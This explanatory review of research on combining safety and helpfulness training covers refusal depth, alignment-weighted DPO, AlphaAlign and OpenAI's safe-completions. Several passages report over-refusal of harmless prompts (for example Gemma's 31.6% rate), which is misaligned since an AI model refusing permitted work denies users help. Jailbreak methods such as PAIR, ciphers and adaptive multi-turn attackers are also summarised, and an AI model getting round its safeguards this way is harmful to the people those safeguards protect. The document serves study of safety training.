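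Reasoning SFT therefore concentrated refusal in both Llama and Gemma, which counts as shallower by the weights measure, but those models did far better on StrongREJECT than the plain SFT models. Only ORPO in Llama improved on plain SFT by both the weights and carry-over measures.

The team argues that safe models should have three properties, and that no method achieved all of them together:

1. Refusal doesn't depend on a few components.
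2. Pushing the model towards safety doesn't reduce its general ability.
3. Developers can correct safety behaviour with small, local edits.

Gemma trained with ORPO had the first property, but it refused 31.6% of harmless prompts. Editing one attention head raised that rate, while shifting the activations of whole layers away from refusal lowered it to about 20%. Llama lacked the second property after every kind of training. Adding a moderate amount of the refusal direction reduced its MMLU accuracy to between 0% and 4%, far below guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Gemma with reasoning SFT was partly correctable, since steering it towards refusal in selected layers lowered attack success by up to 18.8 points. However, it had to write out its reasoning before every answer, which takes extra computing time.

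Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, which suggests that the properties are hard to combine in principle. The first and third conflict almost by definition, because if many components contribute equally to refusal, changing one can't do much. The evidence for the other conflicts comes from three methods and three models of similar size. The team didn't train any model on the two goals separately, so these results don't show that joint training causes the trilemma.

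### Whether refusal can be made to depend on reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues took their SFT prompts from *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, which was motivated by the finding that a model can lose much of its reasoning ability and still refuse. That paper trained a simple classifier on each attention head in the first 11 layers to tell right answers to common-sense questions from wrong ones, then switched off the 10% of these heads whose classifiers did best.

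| Chat model | Reasoning accuracy, before → after | Safe responses to harmful prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

The questions have five options, so guessing would score 20%. The smallest Llama 2 model had lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing but still gave almost no unsafe responses. However, the purpose of the harmful prompts was obvious, so a model could refuse them from the wording alone. The test therefore doesn't show whether reasoning matters when a request is disguised.

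The researchers tried to make refusals depend on reasoning by explicitly teaching models to reason. They had GPT-4o write explanations for the 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety-related examples, fine-tuned base models on them, and then trained on preference pairs. The table shows attack success for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over SORRY-Bench's plain requests and 20 rewordings of them, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages.

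| Training | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary instructions, with reasoning | 16.4% | 58.7% |
| Ordinary and safety examples | 9.2% | 60.5% |
| Ordinary and safety examples, with reasoning | 5.4% | 58.9% |
| The same, then standard DPO | 1.8% | 57.7% |
| The same, then alignment-weighted DPO | 0.8% | 58.3% |

The second row is the most relevant to joint training. Adding reasoning to ordinary instructions halved the attack success rate without any of the safety examples, and the rate also fell in the three other models tested. The explanations for harmless prompts include why the request is safe, so the model was trained to judge requests even when it went on to help. Helpfulness data can therefore teach some of the safety behaviour instead of weakening it.

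The final step, alignment-weighted DPO, addresses answers whose reasoning and conclusion don't match, such as sound reasoning followed by a harmful reply. These made up about 15% of the remaining failures. The method scores the harm in each part separately and gives more weight to the part where the two answers in a pair differ more:

weight on reasoning = difference in reasoning / (difference in reasoning + difference in reply)

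If the two answers' harm scores differ by 0.1 in the reasoning and 0.4 in the reply, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the reply 0.8. Each part then has its own DPO loss, multiplied by its weight.

This weighting added little to standard DPO on the same preference pairs, lowering the attack success rate from 1.8% to 0.8%. Most of that difference came from encoded prompts, where standard DPO's results varied widely between encodings. In the other categories the gap was less than half a percentage point. Training on the pairs brought the larger improvement, and the pairs came only from adversarial harmful prompts. Joint training therefore brought the attack success rate down to 5.4%, and the rest of the reduction came from a separate stage of safety training.

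This is a substantial gain by the carry-over measure, because the tests used requests reworded in many ways. The researchers reported exam scores but not over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the model refusing too much.

It is also doubtful that refusals came to depend on reasoning. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers added a formatting marker to the prompt that made the model skip its written reasoning, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. If the refusals had depended on that reasoning, skipping it should have weakened them more. The researchers count the result as robustness, and for a user it is.

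### Combining both goals in one reinforcement learning run

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained for safety and helpfulness in a single reinforcement learning run, with no safety-only stage. The model assesses each request before answering it. On harmful prompts, it earns reward for refusing. On harmless prompts, it loses reward for refusing and earns extra reward if a reward model rates its answer above the average of several attempts. The method needs only a label for each prompt marking it as harmful or harmless.

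In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works, from 67.7% to 4.6%. The rate of appropriate answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. In the 7B version, PAIR's success rate fell from 44.4% to 0.2%, but the rate of appropriate answers also fell, from 96.3% to 93.1%.

The team also ran the method without the helpfulness reward, and they report that including the reward preserved general ability and did not compromise safety. This is close to the comparison that critics of joint training would need to support their claim, and the result is evidence against it. However, both versions trained on harmless prompts and penalised refusing them, so the experiment removed only part of the helpfulness objective.

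As evidence of deeper alignment, Zhang and colleagues show that words such as "illegal" became more likely early in the response. A model told to assess safety first will naturally use such words, so this is weak evidence that it would stop partway through a harmful answer. The fact that the safety gains carried over to new attacks is better evidence of depth.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

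When training rewards a model for refusing harmful prompts, a stock refusal can get the maximum reward. OpenAI's safe-completion training avoids this by multiplying a helpfulness score h by a safety score s. In the reward Yuan and colleagues describe, s is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

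Rewarding the product of s and helpfulness still provides a training signal after a model has learned to refuse. Suppose three refusals all have s = 1 but have helpfulness scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A reward based only on refusing would be the same for all three, so the model would learn nothing more from them, whereas the product is highest for the third.

Before this stage, SFT teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited high-level answer, and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which is now based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no usable method.

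Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion with refusal training in two models that resembled o4-mini. The models had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT use, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

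Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Ratings from human reviewers, who saw neither the policy nor the models' names, are a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and rated the two equal in the rest.

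The released models o3 and GPT-5 differed in the same direction, though they also differ in much besides safety training. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Both models in the controlled comparison were trained on helpfulness and safety together. They differed in how the reward, the example answers and the policy defined a good response. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of those three, but it shows that two forms of joint training with the same amount of safety training can produce quite different behaviour.

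Safe-completion improved on refusal training by the carry-over measure, because dual-use prompts are the ones whose wording least reveals whether a request is harmful. Yuan and colleagues did not measure output tokens, internal directions, weights or durability. There is some reason to expect a change in output tokens. An answer that begins by helping can become harmful at any point, so under Young's analysis its later tokens should also receive a training signal. Comparing token-by-token divergence between the two controlled models would test this.

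### What OpenAI reports in 2026

OpenAI used safe-completions in all of its GPT-5 models, and the idea still shapes how it evaluates newer ones. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses and actions that its policies allow, so a model can score well without refusing. The card also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

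OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra new training against jailbreaks and tested it without the classifiers that protect the public product, which makes the results more informative about what the model itself learned. To check whether the training carried over to attacks from a new source, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacking model that had not produced any training data. GPT-6 Astra refused at high rates. The gap between its refusal rates and those of earlier models is less informative, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat those models.

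A second test avoids that problem by using attackers that adapt to each model over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would survive a run of 100 only 37% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

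OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The company can therefore make the model more cautious with some users than with others while using the same weights.
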